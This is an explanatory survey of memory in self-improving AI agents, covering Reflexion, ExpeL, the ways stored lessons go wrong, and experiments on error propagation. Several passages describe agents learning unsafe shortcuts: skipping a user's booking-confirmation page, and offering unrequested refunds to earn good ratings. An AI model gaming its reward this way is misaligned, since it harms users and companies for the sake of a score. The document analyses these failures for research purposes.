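# Wrong and unsafe lessons in the memory of self-improving AI agents

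## How agents write lessons and use them again

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task in several steps, using tools or acting in an environment. It might search a website, run a program or fill in a form, then read the result and decide what to do next. The agent's underlying model, called its backbone model, acquired its abilities in training, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) usually stay fixed once the agent is in use. According to Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) in *Always-On Agents*, an agent usually resets after finishing a task and loses whatever it learned along the way.

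Many developers give agents a memory that outlasts the task. The agent saves records of past attempts, or advice that it infers from them, and reads some of this back when similar work comes up. A *lesson* is anything an agent stores to guide later tasks, whether a complete log or a one-line rule. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines a debugging assistant without memory that retries on Monday a fix that crashed the build on Friday. Du also cites a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions. An agent with an actively managed memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while one that relied on a long context alone completed roughly 45%.

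The memory holds whatever the agent put there, right or wrong, and often nobody else has looked at it. The agent can blame a failure on the wrong thing, extend a sound rule to cases where it doesn't hold, or adopt a shortcut that gets tasks done but harms the user.

### The loop, step by step

The agent attempts a task and leaves a *trajectory*, the record of its actions and what it observed after each one. An *evaluator* then judges the attempt. The evaluator may be a person, a program that compares the answer with a key, or a language model, sometimes the same one that did the task. The agent then writes a lesson to memory. When a later task arrives, a *retrieval* step finds stored lessons that resemble it, typically by turning the texts into lists of numbers and finding the closest ones, and adds them to the model's input. The model attempts the new task with these lessons in its input,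 and the agent writes to memory again.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, put the cycle in symbols. Call the new task $\tau_k$. The agent holds a store $M_k$ of past tasks with their trajectories and outcomes, and perhaps a second store $S_k$ of rules and summaries that it has inferred from them. Then:

$$C_k = R(\tau_k,\; M_k \cup S_k,\; B)$$

$$e_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_k, C_k)$$

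$$M_{k+1} = M_k \cup \{(\tau_k, e_k, y_k)\}$$

Here $R$ is retrieval, $B$ limits how much text it may return, and $C_k$ is the text it returns. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the backbone model with fixed weights $\theta$. It takes the task and the retrieved text and produces a trajectory $e_k$. The last line adds the task, the trajectory and the outcome $y_k$ to the store. If the agent also keeps rules, the model also reads some of the stored records, writes a general statement from them and adds it to $S_k$.

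The weights $\theta$ determine how the model turns an input into an output, but the input depends on $C_k$, which changes as the stores grow. The same model can therefore behave differently when it attempts the same task twice.

An agent's stored records influence its later actions, which in turn produce new records. When a new task resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce an output like the stored output, which *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls *experience-following*. This is what memory is for when the stored output was good. If it was bad, the agent may copy the mistake and save the copy as a new record, which is *error propagation*. Wang and colleagues also describe a less direct route, *error reproduction*, in which a faulty rule shapes what the agent does and the agent later infers the same rule from the resulting trajectory, possibly after someone has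 deleted the original.

### What an agent can store

The simplest lesson is a whole trajectory, stored nearly unchanged. It preserves details that may turn out to matter later, but it is long, and it may accurately record a bad attempt.

A *reflection* is a comment on what went wrong in a single attempt, usually a failed one, and what to try instead. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, note that a reflection is stored in memory as its own entry, separate from the trajectory it came from. They count this as an advantage because the agent no longer has to sort through the noise of the original run. However, an agent that reads the reflection later may not have the evidence at hand to check the diagnosis.

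A *distilled rule* covers many tasks. In Du's example, a user corrects an assistant's date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The assistant might then replace the three episodes with one statement, that the user prefers the day before the month. The rule is shorter than the records and easier to apply. But the agent has to decide which details to drop, and Wang and colleagues observe that a rule that succeeds in one task may depend on conditions absent from another.

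Agents can also store *skills*, procedures that they run or follow directly. *Voyager* (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, stores its skills as executable code and retrieves them by similarity of meaning. Its prompt tells the model to make each function "generic and reusable" because it will reuse the function to build larger ones. According to *EvoSkill* (2026), several coding and assistant tools now share a convention in which a skill is a folder with a file of instructions and optional scripts, though people still write most of these skills by hand. Some newer systems test skills before storing them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robotics system that stores a repair only if a fresh agent can reproduce its success on the task it came from. This test screens out repairs that never worked, but a repair can pass it and still fail on every other task.

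### Reflexion: a diagnosis after each failure

Much of the current work builds on two systems from 2023. One of them, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), divides the agent into three roles, all played by language models, except that a simple program sometimes does the scoring. An Actor attempts the task, and an Evaluator scores the trajectory. If the attempt failed, a Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier reflections, then writes a short account of the mistake and a plan for next time. The environment resets, and the Actor tries the same task again with the one to three most recent reflections in its prompt. This continues until the Evaluator accepts the result or the attempts run out.

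In ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores, the agent eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, it solved 91%, while GPT-4 without the loop solved 80%.

The design assumes that the reflection identifies the true cause of the failure. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard, citing the credit assignment problem of working out which of many actions is to blame. They also concede that the method depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself and has no formal guarantee. When the only feedback is a pass or a fail, the agent has to guess which of perhaps thirty actions went wrong.

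Their own example shows how loosely a lesson can be connected to the success that follows it. The task is to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent finds both objects on desk 1, picks up the mug, goes to desk 2, and fails when it tries to use a lamp that is not there. In its reflection, the agent concludes that it should have looked for the lamp first and then the mug. It also notes that the lamp was on desk 1. On the retry it goes to desk 1, again takes the mug first, then switches on the lamp and succeeds. The advice about order therefore contributed nothing to the success, which probably came entirely from the remark about location. An evaluator that sees only the success would have no reason to doubt either part of the reflection.

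An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time, supports the same conclusion. On the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, plain GPT-4 solved 60%. The full method, in which the agent also writes and runs its own tests, solved 68%. With reflection but no tests, the agent solved 52%, four problems fewer than plain GPT-4. That gap is too small to be strong evidence alone, but Shinn and colleagues give the plausible explanation that without tests the agent could not tell whether its program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) uses Reflexion's own logs to show that the assumption about causes fails more systematically.

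In this design, a bad reflection can only affect the agent's work on the task that produced it, because the agent doesn't use it on any other task.

### ExpeL: rules for every task

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is designed to carry lessons from training tasks over to other tasks. Its agent, which runs on GPT-3.5, first works through the training tasks with Reflexion, retrying each failure up to three times, and keeps all the trajectories. GPT-4, a stronger model, then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, and looks for common patterns in lists of four or eight successes from different tasks. It uses what it finds to maintain a list of rules, which it can add to, rewrite, vote for or vote against. A new rule starts with a count of two. Each edit or vote in favour adds one, each vote against subtracts one, and a rule that reaches zero is deleted. At test time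 the agent gets one attempt per task, and its prompt contains the entire list of rules and a few successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks.

Reflexion needed the diagnosis to be right, and ExpeL also needs a rule drawn from a few trajectories to hold for other tasks. Its instructions forbid the rule-writing model to mention the particular trials, because all the rules "should be GENERALLY APPLICABLE". A rule written this way doesn't include where it came from or when it stops being true.

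Evidence suggests that many of the rules carried over to new tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 28% for the same agent without memory. In ALFWorld, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 40%. Some of the gain came from the retrieved trajectories rather than the rules, with the rules mattering more for HotpotQA and the trajectories more for ALFWorld. However, the test tasks came from the same simulated worlds as the training tasks, and those worlds were deterministic. For the shopping benchmark, the researchers replaced randomly drawn prices with fixed averages so that runs would repeat exactly. The agent therefore couldn't learn false lessons from chance failures, such as a server being down, which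 are one of the most common sources of false lessons outside the laboratory. Later comparisons have been mixed, with ExpeL doing better than an agent without memory on some underlying models and far worse on others.

Zhao and colleagues added voting as a safeguard against bad rules, because even a successful trajectory can be clumsy and mislead the rule-writer. But the votes come from a model rereading old trajectories, and no agent acts on a rule during training. A rule's count therefore reflects how well it seems to fit past records and is weak evidence of what happens when an agent follows it. When the researchers also gave Reflexion's diagnoses to the rule-writer, the HotpotQA score dropped from 39% to 29%, about the same as with no memory. They suspect that some of the diagnoses were hallucinations that carried over into the rules. Dixit and colleagues point out that because every rule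 goes into every prompt, a false one reaches every task.

It can be hard to say whether a lesson is wrong. Under one published rule, an agent whose searches have failed several times should "consider that the answer might be in the observations already made". Zhao and colleagues count this rule as a success because the agent stopped giving up and began to offer its best guess, which was sometimes correct. That is good advice on a benchmark where a wrong guess is scored no worse than a blank, but a person who would rather be told that the search had failed might disagree. The rule was also kept when the advice was adapted for another benchmark, FEVER, where the agent checks factual claims and "not enough information" is a legitimate verdict. Overall accuracy there rose from 63% to 70% with the adapted advice, so the advice helped as a whole, but the average cannot show whether this rule contributed.

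ExpeL has the advantage of storing its lessons in plain English. Anyone can read the list and delete a line, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

### Spurious, overgeneralized and unsafe lessons

Lessons can go wrong in different ways. Imagine an agent that books hotels and trains for its users. A hotel site goes down during a payment, and the agent, which sees only that the payment did not go through, writes "card payments fail here". On another site, it struggles to enter the arrival date until it puts the day before the month, and it stores that format as the one to use on all booking sites. Later, it finds a way to skip the page that asks the user to confirm the dates and price. The booking goes through sooner, the evaluator marks it a success, and the agent stores the skip as good practice.

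The note about cards is a *spurious lesson*, one that names the wrong cause for a success or failure. The evaluator was right to record the failure, but the explanation is false. Such a lesson can also keep the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Du describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a service always returns errors for a certain input, and so never tries that input again.

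The date format is an *overgeneralized lesson*, right in some situations but stored or applied as if it held in many more. It works on the site where the agent learned it, but on a site that expects the month first, "04/05" becomes 5 April instead of 4 May, quite possibly with no error message. Lessons can also be overgeneralized over time. Ding and colleagues warn of a skill that an agent distils from one success and replays in a situation it no longer fits.

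Skipping the confirmation page is an *unsafe lesson*, one that helps the agent complete tasks but makes it more likely to harm users or others. Unlike the other two lessons, it may be accurate. Skipping the page saves time, and the lesson would pass a check on whether it predicts success. But a user who would have noticed the wrong month on that page loses the chance to correct it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) raises the same concern about real systems, where an agent may exploit simple heuristics in its memory because they were associated with high scores in the past.

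All three lessons come from attempts at ordinary tasks, unlike poisoned memory, which an attacker plants in the store to cause harm later.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these faults with several methods, which provide different kinds of evidence. Mathematical models can show that a wrong lesson can survive under stated assumptions, but not how often working agents meet those assumptions. Experiments that let a memory grow over many tasks and track the success rate can establish that an agent got worse, but often not which lesson made it worse. Researchers get closer to causes when they read individual lessons, or remove one and run the task again, but this work covers fewer cases. Safety tests compare how many harmful requests an agent carries out before and after it has built up a memory, and related experiments look for shortcuts that an agent learns from success or user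 ratings. Reports from agents in use involve real users and real consequences, but offer little control over other conditions. Trials of remedies also provide evidence about the faults, since a higher success rate after fixing one kind of error is some evidence that the error was doing harm.

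## Theory: why a wrong lesson can survive

An agent that learns from experience can still keep a wrong lesson. For experience to remove the lesson, it must lead to failures, the agent must notice them, and the lesson must then be deleted. Each of these steps can break down. The agent may stop trying the thing it is wrong about, or the evaluator may approve a wrong attempt. A deleted rule may come back through the records it influenced, and some harm may never be counted as failure. The worked examples below use invented round numbers, so they show how each mechanism operates but not how common it is.

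### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

An agent that decides a service is not worth using and never tries it again cannot find out that it was wrong. Du calls this *self-reinforcing error* and regards it as the central risk of reflective memory.

Suppose a tool works 70% of the time, and the agent bans any tool that fails on both of its first two uses. Two failures in a row have a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the agent bans 9 in every 100 such tools. A dozen more attempts would show that these tools are worth using, but the agent never tries them again.

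A poor tool that works only 30% of the time succeeds on both of its first two uses just as often, in 9 cases out of 100. When this happens, the agent rates the tool as perfect and keeps using it. Ten more uses bring three successes on average, for a record of five out of twelve, or 42%, and the rate keeps falling towards 30% with further use. Luck makes the agent overrate and underrate tools equally often, but the agent corrects only the overrating, because it keeps using the tools it overrates.

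The problem may be worse than this example suggests. If the agent bans a tool whenever it fails twice in a row at any point, it will eventually ban every tool that sometimes fails. It would ban the tool that works 70% of the time after about 14 uses on average. Failures also tend to cluster. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent that gets repeated timeouts from an online service, stores "API X failed" and avoids the service in later sessions. If outages cause all of a tool's failures, and any outage during the first use lasts through the second, the agent bans 30 in 100 good tools instead of 9.

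According to Du, a wrong reflection does little harm in a short-lived agent, but it could influence thousands of decisions in one that runs for weeks. Long-running agents are also the ones that need memory most.

In research on organizations, *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. The paper shows that a process that repeats successful actions becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. A person or firm can therefore seem cautious by temperament when the cause is a lopsided set of experiences. The web page *Hot Stove Effect* gives an example from psychology, in which people who wrongly believe that others are untrustworthy avoid them and so never see the evidence against the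 belief.

The bias remains even if the learner only cuts back on an option and never drops it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who observes $k$ payoffs from an option whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the average so far is above zero, the learner takes $h$ more observations, and otherwise only $l$ more. The overall average $\bar{x}_2$ then has the expected value

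$$E[\bar{x}_2] = -\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\left(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\right)$$

which is negative whenever $h$ is larger than $l$, although the true mean is zero. With two observations at the start, ten more after a good start, one more after a bad start and $\sigma = 1$, the expected value is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average. A learner whose first two payoffs average +1 goes on to take ten more, which dilute the lucky start to 2/12, or about 0.17, on average. A learner who starts at −1 takes only one more and stays at about −0.67. The bias grows with $\sigma$, so an erratic option suffers more than a steady one. It fades as observations accumulate, but under an outright ban they never do.

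A learner can stay too pessimistic even when it accounts for how little evidence lay behind a bad impression. Denrell shows this with a Bayesian learner, one that starts with correct expectations about the range of options and gives small samples less weight. The bias disappears when averaged over all learners, but most individual learners are still too pessimistic. In one simulation, half of the options were truly below average, yet 57.7% of the learners ended up believing that theirs was. *Belief Memory* proposes storing several possible conclusions with probabilities instead of a single verdict. Such a memory allows for the possibility that the service works, which "API X failed" does not. But even with this remedy, an agent that calls the service less often when the probability is low would still tend towards pessimism.

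The bias can also run the other way, if the agent gathers more evidence after failures than after successes. Reflexion retries a task after a failure and stops once it succeeds. Suppose a method works half the time, and an agent retries it until it succeeds, then closes the log. The success rate is 100% in a log with one attempt, 50% in a log with two, and so on. These rates average 69% over many logs, so the agent would overrate the method.

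*Is this machine playing?* (2026) seems to show a real case of self-reinforcing error. Its agents learned by keeping notes while they explored a world of blocks and platforms. One agent's notes held the false belief that the Place action could not stack blocks reliably and that the agent should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent's score for its tallest tower rose significantly, which shows that the belief was holding it back. The belief probably lasted because the agent avoided placing blocks, though the edit does not test this. Different agents recorded different false beliefs and some recorded none, which suggests that sharing notes might help. This fits the account in *Hot Stove Effect*, where people escape the bias because friends and employers expose them to things they would otherwise have avoided.

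An overrated tool gets corrected in use only if the agent revises its memory when it meets contrary evidence, and agents don't always do this. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory placed it in a bathroom and described a metal pot as holding an unknown substance, while its observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The agent corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot through several more updates, despite repeatedly observing that the pot was empty. It later got the room wrong again. This one run was selected for illustration, so it shows only that such errors occur.

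An agent can reduce wrong bans by retrying each banned tool and lifting the ban if the tool works. In the example, one retry reduces the wrongly banned tools from 9 in 100 to 2.7, and a second reduces them to 0.8. But the agent also wastes retries on tools that never work. Denrell and March found the same trade-off in general form. Slower, less precise or more forgetful learning makes a learner more willing to try risky and new options, but also more likely to persist with poor ones.

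Du discusses another safeguard, *reflection grounding*, which requires the agent to cite specific episodes for each conclusion, such as three failures before it can call a service unreliable. If failures are independent, this also lowers the figure to 2.7 in 100. But during an outage, three failures are almost as likely as two, and Du acknowledges that the cited evidence may be unrepresentative. The citations would at least let a person check the agent's reasoning.

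### Wrong records that pass the evaluator

Many agents store an attempt only if an evaluator accepts it. Suppose the agent is right on 60% of its tasks, and the evaluator accepts 90% of right attempts and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the evaluator accepts 54 right ones (90% of 60) and 16 wrong ones (40% of 40), so 16 of the 70 stored records, or 22.9%, are wrong.

An evaluator that runs on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. If it misreads a question in the way the agent did, the wrong answer will look right to it. Suppose that for this reason it accepts 70% of wrong attempts. It now lets in 28 wrong records alongside the 54 right ones, and the wrong share rises to 34.1%. In symbols, if the agent is right with probability $p$ and the evaluator accepts right attempts at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, the wrong share of memory is

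$$w = \frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

The share depends heavily on $p$, as the table shows for $a$ = 90%.

| Agent is right on | Wrong share if evaluator accepts 40% of wrong attempts | Wrong share if it accepts 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of tasks | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 60% of tasks | 22.9% | 34.1% |
| 30% of tasks | 50.9% | 64.5% |

On hard tasks, where the agent has the most to gain from good lessons, the same evaluator fills more than half of the memory with mistakes.

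Replacing the evaluator may not be enough to correct wrong lessons. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes how agents store their own wrong attempts with scores that are too high, and how retrieval then amplifies the mistakes. Regrading the records with a stronger model, or one from a different model family, did not automatically repair the memory. The finding is consistent with earlier evidence that language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers and their own output. A different model may share some of these preferences, so regrading with it is less reliable than it appears.

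The percentages measure wrong attempts, not wrong lessons. Even when the evaluator judges an attempt correctly, an agent can draw a spurious lesson from it, as Reflexion's agent did when it blamed a failure partly on the order in which it had looked for a mug and a lamp. An agent can also learn a sound lesson from a wrong attempt if it stores the attempt as a failure.

Testing the lesson itself is difficult. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compared an agent that had lessons in its memory, each written after a single episode, with the same agent without them. Many of the lessons improved results on similar tasks but did damage at the edge of the situations they covered, and broad, vague lessons did more damage than specific ones. Errors could accumulate as the agent wrote more lessons, especially when a lesson only had to improve the result on the episode it came from to be accepted.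 That test is almost bound to miss an overgeneralized lesson, because the lesson does hold in that episode.

### Rules that return after deletion

An overseer who finds a false rule in an agent's memory can delete it, but the rule may already have shaped what the agent did on other tasks. Wang and colleagues give this problem, error reproduction, a formal treatment. As before, $M_k$ is the store of trajectories and $S_k$ the store of rules. To write a rule $s$, a model reads some of the records, $H$, in a step they call $\phi$:

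$$s = \phi(H), \qquad H \subseteq M_k$$

After each task the agent updates its rules:

$$S_{k+1} = \mathcal{U}_k(S_k, \mathcal{A}_k;\, M_{k+1})$$

where $\mathcal{A}_k$ contains the newly written candidates and $\mathcal{U}_k$ is the maintenance procedure, which may add, merge, prune or reject rules. An error can pass through the two stores along this chain:

$$s_{\text{parent}} \rightarrow e_j \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

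Here $e_j$ is a trajectory the agent produced with the old rule in its input, and $H$ includes that trajectory when a model writes the new rule.

A false lesson can survive the deletion of the note that states it. Suppose the hotel agent's notes contain the false lesson "card payments fail here". It makes its next ten bookings on that site by bank transfer, and all ten succeed. Someone then deletes the note but keeps the ten trajectories. A model that looks for a pattern in them will find ten successes, all paid by transfer, and may well write "pay by bank transfer on this site". The ten records are accurate, but none includes an attempt to pay by card, so they don't reveal whether card payments work.

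In an appendix, Wang and colleagues separate the process into three events. They label each trajectory with the stored rules that were in the agent's input at the time, and assume that a fixed protocol flags some rules as faulty.

- *Exposure*: the records $H$ include at least one trajectory made with a flagged rule in the input. Its probability is $q$.
- *Generation*: the new rule is itself flagged. Its probability, given exposure, is $\alpha$.
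- *Admission*: the system stores the new rule. Its probability, given exposure and a flagged rule, is $\eta$.

The chance that all three happen when the agent writes a rule is the product $q\alpha\eta$. If half of the readings involve exposure, 40% of those produce a flagged rule, and the system stores half of the flagged rules, this is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. The total chance of storing a flagged rule is at least 10%, because records without exposure can also produce flagged rules.

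Maintenance can break the chain by making either $q$ or $\eta$ zero. Excluding every exposed trajectory makes $q$ zero, but it also discards any sound experience those trajectories contain. Rejecting every flagged candidate makes $\eta$ zero, provided that the system can recognise faulty rules.

Deletion on its own does less. Let $s_0$ be the faulty rule and $D$ its stored descendants, meaning the rules that trace back to it through the trajectories made under it. If an overseer deletes a set of rules $R$ and leaves the trajectories alone, the stores before (−) and after (+) are related by

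$$S^{+} = S^{-} \setminus R, \qquad D^{+} = D^{-} \setminus R, \qquad M^{+} = M^{-}$$

where the backslash means "without". If $R$ contains only $s_0$, all of its descendants stay, and so do all of the trajectories. The influence need not be permanent, because the overseer can delete the descendants too and the agent may never retrieve the old trajectories again. But the overseer has to know which rules descend from which, and many memory systems keep no such history. Ding and colleagues observe that nothing in a language-model agent prevents a deleted record from surviving in material derived from it.

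Wang and colleagues propose discarding each rule after the task for which the agent wrote it. Rules then can't enter long-term memory directly, but they can still affect it indirectly by shaping a trajectory that the agent keeps.

The quantity $\alpha$ is not a growth rate, and it does not measure how much the old rule caused the new one. If rules written from unexposed records were also flagged 40% of the time, an $\alpha$ of 40% would mean that exposure made no difference. The flags in the experiments also reflect an association between a rule and later success, so a sound rule that the agent happens to use on hard tasks could be flagged. The formal account shows that a deleted error can return, and the experiments found associations between old and new rules that are consistent with this.

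### Harm that the utility measure leaves out

Wrong bans, wrong records and returning rules are errors, and a better-informed agent would do better without them. But an unsafe shortcut may not be an error by the standard the agent is trying to meet.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a self-improving agent in general terms. Here $\theta$ stands for every part of the agent that can change, namely its model, memory, tools and workflow, where earlier it stood for the model's weights alone. After task $i$ the agent has a trajectory $\tau_i$ and feedback $r_i$, and an evolution function $f$ turns the current parts into the next version. The designer's goal is to find the $f$ that gives the highest total utility $u$ over all tasks:

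$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i), \qquad \max_f \sum_{i=1}^{n} u(\tau_i, r_i)$$

In the agents considered here, only the memory changes. The utility $u$ typically depends on the agent's performance, and harm lowers the total only if $u$ includes it.

In the earlier example, an agent skips the page where the user confirms the dates and price. Suppose a completed booking is worth 1 and the time saved by the shortcut is worth 0.02. Suppose also that one booking in 100 now goes through with a mistake the user would have caught, and that the user loses 5 from each such mistake. The expected loss is 0.05 per booking, more than twice the gain, so the user would be better off without the shortcut. But if $u$ counts only completed bookings and time, each booking made with the shortcut scores 0.02 higher, and an $f$ that maximises $u$ will keep it.

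Counting some of the harm may not be enough. Call the gain from a shortcut $g$, the probability of harm $\rho$, the size of the harm $h$, and the share of harm that reaches the measure $c$. The measure penalises the shortcut only if

$$c\,\rho\,h > g$$

If only one user in five reports a bad booking, the recorded loss is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the shortcut still scores better. At least two in five would have to report it before the agent lost anything by skipping the page. Delays make that rate harder to reach, since a user may notice the wrong month only weeks after the agent has stored the booking as a success.

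The feedback can also come from someone the wrong lesson does not harm. *Your Agent May Misevolve* gives the example of a customer-service agent that learns to associate refunds with good ratings and begins to offer refunds that nobody asked for. The company loses money, but the customers are pleased, so the agent scores well if $u$ consists of customer ratings.

Better checks on task success don't help with such a lesson. The bookings really do go through, so a more accurate evaluator would admit the shortcut more reliably. More practice doesn't help either. The agent keeps using the shortcut, so evidence of harm does arise, unlike with the banned tool, but that evidence doesn't affect the score.

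The argument has limits. In practice $f$ is often a language model that writes advice, which is far from a perfect optimiser. Its training to avoid harm may also keep it from recommending a shortcut that it recognises as dangerous. Some unsafe actions make tasks fail, so even a narrow measure will penalise them. The formula shows that a measure based only on performance has no term that penalises a harmless-looking shortcut. Experiments, including those in the same paper, are needed to test whether agents find and store such shortcuts.

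### Why the loop has no fixed direction

None of these arguments shows that an agent's memory must get worse with time. Wang and colleagues say the same of their own results, which concern a single act of writing a rule and do not establish that agents inevitably decline or that every maintenance policy fails.

Extending the evaluator example over many rounds shows why. Suppose the agent is right on 60% of tasks without memory, as before. With memory, it retrieves one record from the previous round for each task and tends to copy it, so it succeeds 80% of the time if the record is right and 10% if the record is wrong. The evaluator again accepts 90% of right attempts, and the accepted records form the memory for the next round.

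If the evaluator accepts 40% of wrong attempts, the agent's success rate rises from 60% to 64% in the first round with memory, then to 66%, and settles at about 68%, with 17% of the memory wrong. If the evaluator accepts 70%, the success rate drops to 56%, then 54%, and settles at about 48%, with 46% of the memory wrong. In the first case, success leads to cleaner records, which lead to more success. The same loop runs in reverse in the second case, and the only difference between the two is how often the evaluator accepts wrong attempts.

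The outcome also depends on how closely the agent copies the records it retrieves. If it succeeded 30% of the time after retrieving a wrong record, instead of 10%, it would do better with memory than without it under either evaluator. With the worse evaluator, its success rate would settle at about 65%.

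## Experiments that store whole past episodes

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, which first appeared in May 2025, Xiong, Lin and colleagues used working agents to study how many wrong attempts an agent stores and how closely it copies them, the two factors from the last worked example. Their agents stored whole attempts, each a task and the agent's output, and wrote no distilled rules. A bad record is therefore easy to define as one with a wrong output, and the researchers had the right answers to check against.

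### Three agents and four storage policies

EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about patient records by writing code. The researchers gave it 2,392 questions on MIMIC-III, a database of critical-care records. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds from a description of the scene. It was given 2,000 scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset, and a planned path counted as a success if it stayed, on average, within 2.5 metres of the recorded one. A third agent read measurements of network traffic in 1,200 cases and chose the type of attack from a list of 34. In most of the experiments, all three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

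Each agent began with a small memory of examples, 180 for the driving agent and 100 for each of the others. For every new task, the medical agent retrieved the four most similar examples and the intrusion detector retrieved three. The driving agent retrieved only one, so if that example was bad, it had no other to compare it with.

Starting from the same initial memory, the researchers compared four policies:

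- *Fixed memory*: the agent keeps its initial examples and stores nothing new.
- *Add everything*: the agent stores every attempt.
- *Language-model evaluator*: the agent stores an attempt if a language model accepts it.
- *Strict evaluator*: the agent stores an attempt if its output agrees with the true answer.

The language-model evaluators were lenient. The medical agent's evaluator was just its own signal that it had finished the task. For the driver, a model judged whether the path generally headed towards the goal without a collision, and its instructions suggested that steady forward movement might be enough. The strict evaluator was an automatic comparison that simulated a person reviewing every attempt.

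| Policy | Medical records: accuracy (records at end) | Driving: success (records at end) | Intrusion detection: accuracy (records at end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Language-model evaluator | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Strict evaluator | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

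The medical agent and the driver did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. The intrusion detector's result changed by only 0.25 points, or three cases out of 1,200. During a run, the success rate stayed flat or declined when agents stored everything, but kept rising with the strict evaluator.

The memory sizes also give a rough count of the wrong records stored. With the language-model evaluator, the medical agent answered about 750 questions correctly but stored 1,781 new records. Even if it stored every correct answer, at least 1,031 of them, or 58%, were wrong. Yet its accuracy was nearly double the fixed-memory agent's. By the same count, at least 24% of the driving agent's new records were wrong with its language-model evaluator, and that agent did worse than with fixed memory.

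The share of wrong records alone therefore doesn't determine whether a memory helps. The medical agent started with very low accuracy and saw four examples at a time. A program that gives a wrong answer may also still contain the right table names and most of the right steps, whereas the driving agent can reuse much less of a wrong path.

### Does the agent copy what it retrieves?

To study how closely the agents followed their memories, Xiong and colleagues calculated two scores for each task. *Input similarity* measures how much the current task resembles the retrieved one. For the medical agent, this was the similarity between the texts of the two questions, taking the closest of the four retrieved. *Output similarity* measures how much the new output resembles the stored one. The medical agent's outputs were programs, so the researchers used a tool that detects plagiarised code. For the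 driver, they compared two paths $v_1$ and $v_2$ with

$$\exp(-\gamma\,\lVert v_1 - v_2\rVert^2), \qquad \gamma = 1$$

which is 1 when the paths are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. For the intrusion detector, they compared packet features on the input side and the agent's written answers on the output side.

As the memory grew, the agents found closer matches to each new task, and their outputs became more like the stored ones, a pattern called experience-following. Fixed memories contained few close matches, and input and output similarity both stayed low. When the retrieved task closely matched the new one, the driving agent had a high success rate with the strict evaluator but a much lower one with the policies that let more errors into memory.

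These correlations are weaker evidence of copying than they look. Similar tasks tend to have similar right answers, so two outputs would resemble each other even if the agent had ignored its memory. The researchers also plotted running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, and any two quantities that drift upwards as the memory grows will appear to move together, even if they are unrelated within a single task.

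Another problem with the driving result is that, according to the paper's appendix, the output score compares the predicted path with the true path, not the retrieved one. Such a score would measure accuracy, not copying. The description is probably a mistake, because the driver with fixed memory succeeded more often than the driver that stored everything, yet had lower output similarity.

In slides on the paper's published version for a Japanese reading group (*最先端NLP勉強会2026*), Ida (2026) notes that the correlation was stronger with language-model evaluators than with the strict evaluator. Ida suggests a possible loop in which a model approves the kind of output that models tend to rate highly, the agent copies it, and the model approves the copy. This would be the shared blind spot described earlier, but the correlation alone can't confirm it.

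### Replacing stored outputs with true ones

A better test of error propagation changes only the stored outputs. For each policy, Xiong and colleagues ran the driving agent a second time with the same retrieved scenes for every task, but replaced the agent's stored paths with the true ones. Any consistent difference between the two runs therefore came from errors in the stored paths.

The version with true paths did better from the start. The gap widened over time when the driver stored everything or used the language-model evaluator. With the strict evaluator the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the driver did slightly better with its own records than with the true ones. A possible reason is that the "true" path is the one a human driver took, which may not be the best example for a model to imitate.

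The immediate gap shows that wrong records reduced the driver's success. The widening gap is what error propagation would produce, but part of the widening could have another cause. A larger memory contains closer matches, and if the driver follows close matches more faithfully, a correct record becomes more useful and a wrong one more damaging, even if no error passes from one record to the next. Tracing particular mistakes through the memory would have separated the two causes.

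In another test, Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the paths in the driver's initial memory, then ran the driver on the first 500 scenes without letting it store anything new. The success rate dropped rapidly. Because the memory never changed, errors could not spread, so the test shows only that retrieving bad records hurts performance. Random noise also differs from agents' own mistakes, which can all be biased in the same direction.

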